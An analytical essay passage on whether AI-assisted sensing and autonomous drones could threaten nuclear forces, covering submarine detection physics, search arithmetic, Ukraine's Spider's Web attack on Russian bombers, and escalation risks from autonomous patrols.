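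To pose a real threat to a mobile force, an attacker would therefore have to track nearly all of its launchers at the same time after they had dispersed, including at night and under cloud. Its software would have to cope with decoys it had never seen, and the attacker would need positions only minutes old and weapons close enough to use them. Tracking a few launchers on exercise or scoring well on a set of test images would be weak evidence that an attacker could do this. Leaders might still believe in the capability without better proof. Horowitz describes early "hype periods" in which people think a technology works better than it does, and an attacker who made that mistake could launch a strike that would fail.

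## Finding missile submarines with AI

A missile submarine is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear ballistic missiles. It is about 170 metres long and 13 metres across, far bigger than a missile truck, but it has far more space to hide in. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Satellites can spot a submarine in port or on the surface. Once it dives, most of the sensors that can find missile trucks are useless, because light and radar waves fade quickly in seawater. Sound travels much further, so navies have mostly hunted submarines by listening for them.

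### Sonar and its limits

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the noise of a submarine's pumps, gears and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener, so the traditional threat to missile submarines is a quiet attack submarine with passive sonar. But the hunter can hear a submarine only if it stands out from the noise of ships, waves and marine life, and engineers have spent decades making submarines quieter. Stefanick cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as an example of how hard it is for modern submarines to detect each other.

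He also reproduces Chinese naval researchers' estimates of how far away American hydrophone arrays could detect a Chinese submarine near the Miyako Strait, between Taiwan and the main islands of Japan. The ranges below combine two methods of analysing the sound.

| Type of array | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Fixed to the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

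Missile submarines on patrol can move slowly, which makes them much harder to detect. The seabed array performs better because it is longer, which helps it reject noise from other directions. It can also draw power and send data through a cable to the shore. But it cannot follow a submarine that has passed, and an enemy can jam it or cut the cable. The strait is about 250 kilometres wide, so even a good array would not cover all of it. Seabed arrays are best suited to guarding narrow passages between seas.

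The ranges in the table are wide because ocean conditions vary so much. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan Island, a small change in direction can alter the loss of sound along its path by 20 to 30 decibels, a 100- to 1,000-fold difference in the sound energy that arrives. In the Barents Sea, shipping has recently raised the noise level about tenfold per decade. *Climate Change and Military Power*, a 2024 study, found that warming was reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it examined.

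Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo, and can then move off. Coatings on the hull also absorb some of the pulse. In Chinese measurements in the Yellow Sea, one active sonar had a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. A navy can improve on this by placing many silent receivers far from the source of the pulse. This works best in waters the navy controls, where it does not need to conceal the source.

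### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a low-flying aircraft can detect the distortion from about one kilometre away. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so extending the range tenfold requires a sensor a thousand times as sensitive. Some proponents of quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effects on atoms or other quantum systems, claim a range of six kilometres. Stefanick objects that decoys could easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

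A moving submarine also leaves a wake, which can change the water's temperature and the pattern of waves on the surface. Radar satellites can sometimes detect these effects, but they are much less likely to do so when the submarine is slow and deep or the wind is strong. Researchers have studied this since the 1970s, but there is still no public evidence that radar can reliably find missile submarines on patrol.

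Lasers can penetrate the upper layers of clear water but not thick cloud, and cloud covers between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait on average. A satellite searching with a laser moves at about seven kilometres a second, so it must fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull ten metres wide three times. At one joule per pulse, this takes a two-kilowatt laser, which has a fifth of the power of the weakest laser weapons. Any other object ten metres across would produce a false contact.

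### What machine learning adds

Machine learning is most useful for separating a submarine's faint sound from the noise. Sonar software checks samples of sound for submarines thousands or millions of times an hour. As with warning systems, a setting that misses fewer submarines causes more false alarms. Engineers can reduce both errors by using longer sonar arrays or listening for longer, until fluctuations in the ocean distort the signal too much for either to help.

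A neural network trained on recordings may learn patterns that older software misses. It can also help to distinguish a submarine from a fishing boat, or combine reports from several sensors. According to Stefanick, the most successful systems combine neural networks with models of ocean physics and conventional signal processing. Published systems still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and nobody has comprehensively tested how well they work as sea conditions change. A navy is also unlikely to have many recordings of a rival's quietest submarine at patrol speed to use as training data, but it can record its own coastal waters for years. Stefanick therefore expects neural networks to be more useful to a navy protecting its submarines near home than to one hunting submarines far away.

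Machine learning might also find a submarine that makes no detectable noise. In 2015 the Washington think tank CSBA suggested that computers could compare the expected noise of waves and marine life with the noise that sensors measure, and locate a submarine by the sounds its hull reflects or blocks. The submarine could emit sounds of its own to mask the effect. A simpler deception is to have a decoy play a recording of a real submarine. Shallow water filters out many of the high-frequency details that would expose the decoy.

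The US Navy tested AI sonar near Hawaii in July 2026 (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Helicopters dropped sonar buoys, and a Lockheed Martin system called SensorMAX analysed their data and helped the crews identify targets. Lockheed said that operators on the ground retrained the system on new sounds within minutes and sent the update to the helicopters by encrypted radio. If this works in war, it would help against unfamiliar submarines and decoys, which trained classifiers handle badly. It would not show how much further away the Navy could hear a quiet submarine, and the size of the search depends on that distance.

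### The arithmetic of searching an ocean

Suppose a searcher detects every submarine that comes within five kilometres on either side. Its sweep width *W* is ten kilometres, and travelling at speed *v* for time *t*, it sweeps an area *Wvt*. If the submarine stayed still in an area *A*, the searcher would be certain to find it by covering the area in parallel strips. But a moving submarine may enter a strip that the searcher has already covered, so the search may miss it.

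The simplest model of this treats each short stretch of the search as an independent chance of success. If there are *n* stretches, the chance of missing the submarine on all of them is (1 − *Wvt*/*nA*)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches exp(−*Wvt*/*A*), so the chance of at least one detection is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*Wvt*/*A*).

The table applies the formula to a ten-day search at 15 km/h.

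| Searchers | Sweep width of each | Patrol area | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 km | 1,000,000 km² | 3.5% |
| 1 | 20 km | 1,000,000 km² | 7% |
| 100 | 10 km | 1,000,000 km² | 97% |
| 1 | 10 km | 100,000 km² | 30% |

Doubling the sweep width is a considerable technical achievement. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of distance, so doubling the range means detecting a signal a quarter as strong. Even with that improvement, a single searcher would fail 93 times in 100. To match 100 searchers through range alone, it would have to detect a signal one ten-thousandth as strong.

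The chance of finding a missile submarine depends heavily on the number of searchers and the size of the patrol area. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, divided between two oceans and needed for many other jobs. Cheap underwater drones could increase the number of searchers much more than better software could increase detection range. A navy that keeps its missile submarines in a small sea near home gives up much of the protection of the open ocean, but its own ships, aircraft and seabed sensors can help defend them.

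False alarms reduce the chance further. If a searcher gets one false alarm for every five hours of searching and takes five hours to investigate each one, it spends half its time on false alarms, and the chance in the first row falls to 1.8 per cent. Software that doubles the sweep width but also causes this many extra false alarms does not raise the chance.

Stefanick applies the same kind of calculation to a search for five missile submarines. Each is in a known area of 600,000 square kilometres, and two American attack submarines search each area at 10 km/h. He assumes that the attack submarines detect every missile submarine within ten kilometres, with no false alarms and no enemy interference. If the missile submarines stayed still, finding all five would take 63 days. If they moved, the chance of finding all five would be only about 10 per cent after 60 days. After about 180 days, the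 chance of finding each one would be 95 per cent, and the chance of finding all five would be 77 per cent.

An attacker would need about an 85 per cent chance of finding each of the five submarines to have a 45 per cent chance of disarming the opponent, the level that made a first strike tempting in the earlier game. At Stefanick's search rate, the attack submarines would need four months to reach those odds. They would also have to keep tracking every submarine they found until they had found the last one.

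### Why finding a submarine is not tracking it

A submarine's detected position goes out of date just as a truck's does, and at sea there are no roads to narrow the search. An hour after a hunter loses contact, a submarine that can move at 10 km/h may be anywhere within an area of 314 square kilometres. After a day, that area grows to about 181,000 square kilometres, which is larger than the small patrol area in the table. A disarming strike requires current positions for the whole fleet at once. If an attacker knew where each of ten submarines was 90 per cent of the time, and the chance of losing track of one was independent of the others, it would know where all ten were only 35 per cent of the time.

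The alternative is to follow each submarine continuously, ideally from when it leaves port. American attack submarines did this to Soviet missile submarines in the Cold War. Passive sonar mainly gives the direction of a sound, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. It needs to be quieter and faster than its target to do this reliably without being heard. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain as large an acoustic advantage over Russia or China as it had over the Soviet Union.

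A hunter that trails a missile submarine also takes a risk, because the submarine can lead it past its own side's seabed sensors, a practice called delousing. The hunter may also run into a hostile sensor before it finds the submarine. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely to detect the hunter in any given hour as the hunter is to detect the submarine, there is a 75 per cent chance that they will find the hunter first. Adding more sensors raises that chance.

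Drones could replace attack submarines, but endurance and communication limit them. Stefanick cites a Chinese study in which a large drone with an improved power system could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, but only 560 kilometres at twice that speed. Both distances are shorter than the 3,600 kilometres that the searcher in the table covers in ten days. Diesel engines would give a drone more range but make it easier to hear. A quiet nuclear-powered drone would be nearly as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

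Short-lived drones could follow a submarine in relays, but nobody knows in advance where each handover will take place, so a replacement would have to be within calling range wherever the submarine went. That range is limited because radio barely penetrates seawater and a loud acoustic signal would warn the submarine. Stefanick assumes a range of ten kilometres, which he considers generous. Spacing drones ten kilometres apart across ten million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, not counting those in transit or under repair. By the search formula, about 1,000 drones would have a 97 per cent chance of detecting a given submarine in the same area at least once in ten days. Continuous tracking would therefore take about a hundred times as many drones as a single detection. The figure of 100,000 depends on the relay design and would fall if drones could predict a submarine's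 route or communicate quietly over longer distances.

Some analysts are much more worried about drones. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* treats it as certain that drones will eventually be able to track American missile submarines. It points out that a submarine has trouble hearing a small, slow drone against background noise, and gives away its own position if it uses active sonar to look for one. This is a good argument that drones could get close without being noticed, but it does not show that they could stay close for weeks.

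### Sanchez's review of the technologies

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), published in *International Security* in August 2026, examined the technologies that people most often cite when they predict that submarines will no longer be able to hide. Sanchez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used order-of-magnitude estimates to assess whether each one could improve the detection of missile submarines.

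He explained the reasoning in a talk on the same research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. He argued that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection, and that satellite sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. He considered using AI to process passive sonar the most promising method, but the results in the unclassified literature pointed to "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary" gains. The article concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

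The search formula shows why incremental improvements in detection matter so little in the open ocean. If software doubled the range of every hydrophone, a lone searcher would still have only a seven per cent chance of finding a submarine. The same improvement could matter more in a small sea or against a noisier submarine. The reassurance in a summary of the article from Harvard's Belfer Center applies only to forces that are survivable now, which may not include every Chinese or Indian submarine.

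Order-of-magnitude estimates work well for ruling out methods that fall short by a factor of a thousand. They are less reliable for a combination of smaller improvements, such as better sonar, more drones and better intelligence about departures from port, because these multiply one another's effects. The unclassified literature is also an uncertain guide to what navies can do in secret. These limitations give little reason to expect that submarines will become easy to find soon, but they make the forecast less certain for 2050 than for 2030.

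Bruce Jones and David Victor reached a similar conclusion in *AI below the waterline* (2026), published in September by Brookings, a Washington think tank. They write that the laws of physics keep the seas "far from transparent" for now. According to a summary in the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks of sensors and weapons that use AI, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Jones told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that crossing the Atlantic or Pacific uses up much of a drone's space, energy and computing power. The US Navy's extra-large drone, the Orca, is about five years late. The study is not a fully independent check on Stefanick, who is a Brookings fellow and thanks Jones for his help.

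### Could AI speed up the invention of better sensors?

All these assessments are based on sensors that scientists already understand. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI sped up research on the sensors themselves. It imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of progress, taking sensors to the level they would otherwise have reached in 2130. America's new Columbia-class missile submarines are due to serve until about 2080. Before the last of the twelve had first deployed, sensors would be fifty years ahead of what its designers might have expected at the end of its life.

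The paper presents this as a scenario to motivate research, not as a forecast, but it describes one way the scenario could begin. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, but they need intense cooling, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Generative AI is starting to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and such a material might let a navy spread magnetic sensors over large areas. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026.

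Better magnetic sensors are still limited by the cube law, and a range of six kilometres gives a sweep width of only 12. But an aircraft can carry a magnetic sensor and search much faster than a submarine can. If aircraft took turns keeping one such sensor in the air at 300 km/h for ten days, they would have about a 58 per cent chance of passing within range of a submarine somewhere in a million square kilometres. This ignores false alarms, decoys, the submarine's depth and the enemy's air defences, any of which could ruin the search. Even so, a new sensor could help a search far more than better sonar would, because a much faster vehicle could carry it.

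Faster science does not necessarily lead to faster deployment, because a navy still has to test a sensor at sea in different seasons, manufacture it in quantity, and learn to tell submarines from everything else it detects. AI would also speed up work on quieter machinery, decoys and jamming. The submarine's owner can fit some of these to an existing boat, but it cannot easily make a 170-metre steel hull smaller. The strongest part of the OpenAI argument is that a hunter can replace its sensors many times during the forty years its target keeps the same hull.

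It is uncertain how much AI will accelerate physical research. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements and no sound way to project them. They also quote the sceptics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI could even slow science if better predictions keep researchers attached to flawed theories. OpenAI has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will transform research, though this does not make the scenario wrong.

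Earlier forecasts are a reason for some caution. In 2015 CSBA warned that new ways of detecting submarines without relying on their noise might make traditional submarine operations far riskier. Eleven years later, Sanchez found that applying AI to that noise was the only method likely to help. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warned in its subtitle that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, now expects that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, partly by predicting where submarines will go. Asia Times cites his forecast alongside Chinese articles claiming that one such system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to five per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reply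 that this would take several layers of connected sensors and probably a great deal of data on the target's sound.

### Evidence that would decide the dispute

A sea trial against a quiet submarine at patrol speed would test AI sonar better than scoring a classifier on recorded sounds. The submarine should be one that was not in the software's training data, and its crew should be free to evade and use decoys. If AI sonar detected it at several times the usual range, in different seasons and without more false alarms, Sanchez's description of the gains as evolutionary would no longer be accurate. If a relay of drones then followed it for several weeks, the main argument against continuous tracking would fail too.

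Evidence about the pace of research would test the OpenAI scenario. A practical superconducting sensor that worked without intense cooling would be an early sign, especially if AI had found the material. A sharp fall in the time between a laboratory result and a working sensor at sea would be stronger evidence. If AI keeps producing promising materials and algorithms but sea trials still take as long as before, the scenario's century of progress will not arrive by 2040.

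Much of this evidence may stay secret. China has its own "Transparent Oceans" programme, and Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that his conclusions about China's undersea modernisation were tentative because so little information is public. Pruet and colleagues list discoveries made inside a data centre, with few outward signs, as an open uncertainty about AI. Stefanick argues that any network able to track submarines across an ocean would be highly visible, since it would need many sensors, communication links and maintenance bases. A rival could therefore miss the discovery but still see the network being built and have time to respond. It would have much less warning if its submarines were confined to a small sea, where tracking them takes fewer sensors.

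## Attacking nuclear forces with autonomous weapons

A military that has found a missile truck still has to hit it before it moves. At 40 km/h, the truck could be anywhere within an area of 314 square kilometres by the end of a ballistic missile's 15-minute flight. An autonomous drone might already be nearby. If it is circling five kilometres away at 150 km/h, it can reach the truck's last known position in two minutes. The truck can travel at most 1.3 kilometres in that time, so the drone has to search less than six square kilometres, which it can do with its own camera.

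### What autonomy adds

Loitering munitions are drones that circle until they detect a target, then dive into it. Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence* describes versions that hunt for radars, ships or tanks using criteria their operators set in advance. Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie note in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* that the United States built prototypes of such a weapon more than twenty years ago, and that anti-ship missiles already pick out their targets without outside direction.

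An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that recognises targets with its own computer doesn't need the link, but then nobody checks its choices. If drones flag ten lookalike lorries for every real launcher, as in the earlier false-alarm example, and attack everything they flag, they will waste ten shots out of eleven. Commanders also can't recall a drone they can't reach, even if the crisis ends while it is in the air.

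Using large numbers of drones can make up for some of the waste. Johnson expects swarms of hundreds to overwhelm air defences that would easily stop a single drone. The swarms might also jam or destroy early-warning systems, which would clear the way for other weapons to carry out the disarming attack.

Because these drones carry conventional explosives, a government might think it could disarm a rival without crossing the nuclear threshold. The rival would then have to decide whether to be the first to use nuclear weapons, with only those that survived the attack. But it might consider a conventional attack enough to justify a nuclear response. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that the United States said in 2018 that it would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks".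 A 2022 North Korean law allows pre-emptive nuclear use if the country comes under attack, even by a state without nuclear weapons.

### Easy and hard targets

Parked bombers are easy targets because they are fragile, full of fuel and visible to commercial satellites. Submarines in port, early-warning radars and above-ground command posts are also in known places. An attacker hardly needs AI to find any of these, and the main problem is getting drones close enough. Missile silos are in known places too, but they are built to withstand far larger explosions than a small drone can produce.

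Dispersed launchers and submarines at sea are much harder to attack because the attacker has to find them first. Autonomy shortens the last step of an attack but does little to help with the search.

Destroying the easy targets could still prevent retaliation, because surviving launchers need an order to fire.

### The arithmetic of a disarming attack

Suppose a state has 50 launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 2.5 launchers survive. The attacker has a 7.7 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of destroying all 50, and a 46 per cent chance of leaving three or more. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.8 per cent (the fiftieth root of 0.9) against each launcher.

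Cheap drones seem to offer a way to reach that figure. If one drone has an even chance of destroying a launcher, nine drones will all fail only once in 512 attempts, a success rate of 99.8 per cent. So 450 drones would be enough for 50 launchers. If the drones also had to attack ten lookalikes for every launcher, the attacker would need about 5,000. That number is large but not absurd. CEPA's *One Year On, Ukraine’s Airfield Blitz Still Echoes* cites an estimate that Ukraine launched more than 2,000 missiles and drones against Russia in April 2026 alone.

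But large numbers help only against launchers that the drones can find. Suppose each launcher has a two per cent chance of being in a tunnel the attacker doesn't know about. Then the success rate against each one can't exceed 98 per cent, and the chance of destroying all 50 can't exceed about 36 per cent, however many drones the attacker sends.

These figures also assume that the launchers survive or are destroyed independently of one another, which is unlikely. Drones running the same software make the same mistakes, so camouflage that works against one may work against all of them. A leak could also warn the whole force at once. In the table below, each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but some or all of its five per cent chance of survival comes from a single fault that would spare every launcher.

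| Chance of a shared fault | Success against each launcher if there is no fault | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 2% | 96.9% | 2.5 | 21% |
| 4% | 99% | 2.5 | 57% |
| 5% | 100% | 2.5 | 95% |

The average number of survivors is the same in every row, so an attacker can learn little about its prospects from that average. In the last row, the attack destroys the entire force 19 times out of 20 and otherwise leaves all 50 launchers intact. An attacker can't measure the chance of a shared fault, because it can't rehearse against the real force, and it may also overlook the possibility. If planners calculated a 90 per cent chance of complete success but missed a 10 per cent chance of a shared fault, the true chance of complete success would be 81 per cent.

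An eight per cent chance of escaping retaliation would not tempt a leader who expected peace. But a leader who thought nuclear war was coming anyway, like the fatalistic leaders Davis described, would follow the logic of damage limitation and compare facing 50 missiles with facing an average of 2.5. Suppose each missile carries one warhead and missile defences stop 80 per cent of the warheads. If all 50 launchers fired, about ten warheads would get through. After a first strike, an average of 0.5 would get through, with a 61 per cent chance that none did.

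### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. It had spent 18 months planning the attack, which it called Spider's Web. Kateryna Bondar describes the method in CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Ukrainian operatives smuggled about 150 drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins. Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, took the cabins to fuel stations and lay-bys near the bases. The operatives then opened the roofs remotely, and 117 drones took off. They struck four bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an attack on a fifth base failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

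Accounts differ on how autonomous the drones were. Bondar writes that operators outside Russia flew them over the Russian mobile phone network, while an open-source autopilot kept them stable when the signal lagged. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had studied the same types of aircraft in Ukrainian museums and may have used the results to train software that recognised weak points such as fuel tanks. Bondar found no public confirmation that any drone attacked by itself. According to the SBU's official account, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, some drones lost their signal, followed a planned route using AI, and detonated automatically at a specific target. Dahlgren and MacKenzie go further, writing that drones "independently located and struck targets".

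People probably flew most of the drones, with software taking over when the link failed. The attack therefore shows that cheap drones can destroy nuclear-capable aircraft, but it is weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. Russia could have stopped many of the drones by shutting down mobile service around its bases, an obvious weakness that more autonomy would have removed.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them. A senior NATO official, quoted in Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025), gave a similar number hit but said far fewer were destroyed. Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reported American estimates of up to 20 hit and about ten destroyed. Reuters also reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said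 the aircraft were only damaged and that Russia would repair them.

*Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives the best-supported count. From foreign officials' statements and analysts' studies of satellite images, Liang concluded that Ukraine had probably destroyed seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also count seven Tu-95s destroyed in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. Those seven are about 11 per cent of the roughly 65 bombers that Dahlgren and MacKenzie assign to Russia's strategic nuclear force. Much higher percentages also circulate, partly because some analysts count only the bombers that were fit to fly.

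Each drone cost between $600 and $1,000, so the 117 that took off cost at most $117,000. Even allowing for a year and a half of intelligence work, the cost advantage was much larger than the ten-to-one advantage that worried Wohlstetter.

The bombers were also unusually exposed. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, explains that they need runways at least three kilometres long and that only four Russian airfields were suitable as permanent bases. Russia had not built shelters for the bombers, partly because planners assumed nobody would risk a nuclear response by attacking them.

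### Russia's response

*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, points out that Moscow had long insisted a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but this did not deter Kyiv from attacking those forces. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows it to consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Dahlgren and MacKenzie think the attack met this condition, but Russian leaders could easily have decided otherwise. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 200 warheads at its bomber bases and nearly 1,600 on land-based and submarine-launched missiles, and Ukraine had attacked none of those missiles.

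Russia's initial public reaction was muted. Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would have to respond, and large conventional attacks on Ukraine followed. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider’s Web yet to come* (2025) reported that Western diplomats expected further attacks, perhaps on government buildings. Dahlgren and MacKenzie saw no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture. Satellite images show that Russia later moved most of its Tu-95 bombers to Ukrainka, in the Far East, and scattered its newer Tu-160s.

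### Missile submarines near port

Starchak warned that the next attack of this kind might be on submarines in dock. The US Navy has the same worry. In *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*, Peck (2026) reported in July that the Navy was asking companies for ways to protect missile submarines against mines, anti-tank rockets and "autonomous swarms", both in port and on the surface while travelling to and from their dive points. Ukraine claims that in 2025 it damaged a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk with an underwater drone.

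The Navy was surveying what industry could offer, and its request does not show that anyone is planning such an attack. But an attacker would need to know only where the base is and when a submarine is leaving, so the danger does not depend on the advances in ocean sensing that Sanchez and Stefanick doubt. The damage to a deterrent would depend on how many submarines are already at sea. A navy with four missile submarines and one on patrol could lose three-quarters of its fleet in port, while a larger navy with several on patrol would still have a formidable force.

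Attacking a docked missile submarine would also carry more political risk than attacking bombers. Hoffmann argues in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (Missile Matters) that Russia never expected its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war and relies on submarines and mobile missiles to retaliate. He thinks Russia would see the destruction of a docked missile submarine as crossing a much more serious threshold.

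### When conventional and nuclear forces are entangled

Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled when they share missiles, bases, radars or communications, so that an attack on one also threatens the other. For example, the Russian bomber crews that fire conventional Kh-101 cruise missiles at Ukraine also train to fire the nuclear version, the Kh-102. China's conventional and nuclear missiles share some command networks, according to *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*.

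*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that this could lead to a nuclear war that neither side intended, because conventional weapons can increasingly threaten satellites and command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. One route is "misinterpreted warning", in which a state destroys an early-warning radar to help its conventional missiles get through, and its opponent concludes that a nuclear attack is about to follow. Another is the "damage-limitation window". A state that is losing its sensors may fear that it will soon be unable to limit the damage of a nuclear war, for example because its missile defences need those sensors, and may feel pressure to act before that happens. In the game from the first section, the attack on the radar raises the opponent's estimate of *p*, and the closing window makes waiting less attractive.

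Both an incoming missile's target and its warhead can be ambiguous. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which reportedly used AI for guidance and target recognition, at an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had an interest in making India look reckless, but missile flight times between the two countries are short.

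Nobody would mistake a small drone for a nuclear missile, but small drones are worse at distinguishing conventional from nuclear targets. An image classifier cannot tell which of two launchers carries a nuclear warhead if they look the same from outside. A commander who sends autonomous drones to destroy conventional launchers may therefore destroy nuclear ones without knowing it, while the other side sees its deterrent shrinking. It may also be unclear who launched the attack. The SBU claimed its attack immediately, but Starchak asks how a government would identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility.

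### Why these attacks have not led to nuclear use

Some analysts think these fears are exaggerated. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points to past strikes on systems that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, none of which led to nuclear war. Entanglement may even help prevent attacks, since an attacker can't be sure how many nuclear targets it faces and may decide that hitting any shared system is too risky. Starchak concludes from Spider's Web that such attacks will not provoke a Russian nuclear response during a local conventional war.

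A few cases are weak evidence for that conclusion. Besides Spider's Web and the strike on Rawalpindi, Ukraine hit nuclear-capable bombers in 2022 and 2023 and early-warning radars in 2024. Even if each of these five attacks had carried a ten per cent risk of nuclear use, there would have been a 59 per cent chance that none of them led to it.

Spider's Web was also less dangerous than a similar attack by a nuclear rival would be. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. Russia had also been using the bombers against Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine's motive for attacking them was obvious.

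Russia has reacted more strongly when it believed that nuclear-armed states were helping Ukraine. Dahlgren and MacKenzie note that Russia played down the loss of bombers to Ukrainian drones in 2023. After the 2024 radar strikes, which Russia blamed partly on Western support, Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical" response. Later that year, Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia, and Russia responded by launching an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads. If Russia's reaction depends this much on who it thinks is behind an attack, Ukraine's experience is a poor guide to what would happen between two nuclear powers.

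The strike on Rawalpindi is a closer comparison, since India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. It is some evidence that a nuclear power can absorb a conventional strike near its command centres without using nuclear weapons. But the fighting lasted only a few days, and India was not systematically destroying Pakistan's launchers. No state has yet tried to do so against a nuclear-armed rival. Spider's Web may make an attempt more likely if leaders conclude from it that threats to answer such attacks with nuclear weapons are bluffs. They might then test that belief on a country whose whole deterrent is 50 launchers.

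## How clashes between autonomous weapons can escalate

Autonomous weapons could start a fight that nobody planned, unlike Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers, which took 18 months to plan. If two rivals send armed machines to patrol the same area and let them shoot under standing rules, one machine's mistake could lead the others to open fire before any officer hears about it.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental when a malfunction or human error makes a state do something it did not intend. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately without knowing it is crossing a line its rival cares about. A clash between autonomous patrols could involve both.

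### One encounter, step by step

Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals, North and South, each fly eight armed drones over a disputed stretch of sea. Radio links are unreliable there, so the drones are programmed with rules for acting without an operator. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Where a person could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | Officers on both sides approve a rule that a patrol under fire may fire back | The officers could require human approval, or tell patrols to retreat |
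| 0 seconds | A Northern drone swerves to avoid a collision, and Southern software classifies the swerve as an attack | A Southern supervisor could reject the classification, if the link works |
| 3 seconds | A Southern drone shoots the Northern one down | The supervisor could veto the shot, but has had only three seconds |
| 8 seconds | The other Northern drones return fire by rule | A Northern supervisor could order a retreat, but must first work out what happened |
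| 1 minute | Most of both patrols are gone, and other patrols are arriving | Commanders could recall the other patrols |
| 5 minutes | Duty officers report the losses | They could call the other side on a hotline |
| 1 hour | Each government considers retaliation | Leaders could wait for an investigation |

South's first shot is an accident, because its officers never meant to attack a drone that was avoiding a collision. North returns fire under a rule its officers chose, though they did not expect a software error to trigger it. Each capital then gets an honest but misleading report. North's records show an unprovoked attack. South's records show an enemy drone starting an attack and the rest of that drone's patrol opening fire seconds later, which seems to confirm that the attack was real.

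*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) argues that AI could make a state misjudge how far its rival thinks a conflict has gone. In this example, North might see a strike on a Southern drone base as a restrained response, while South would see it as a second attack.

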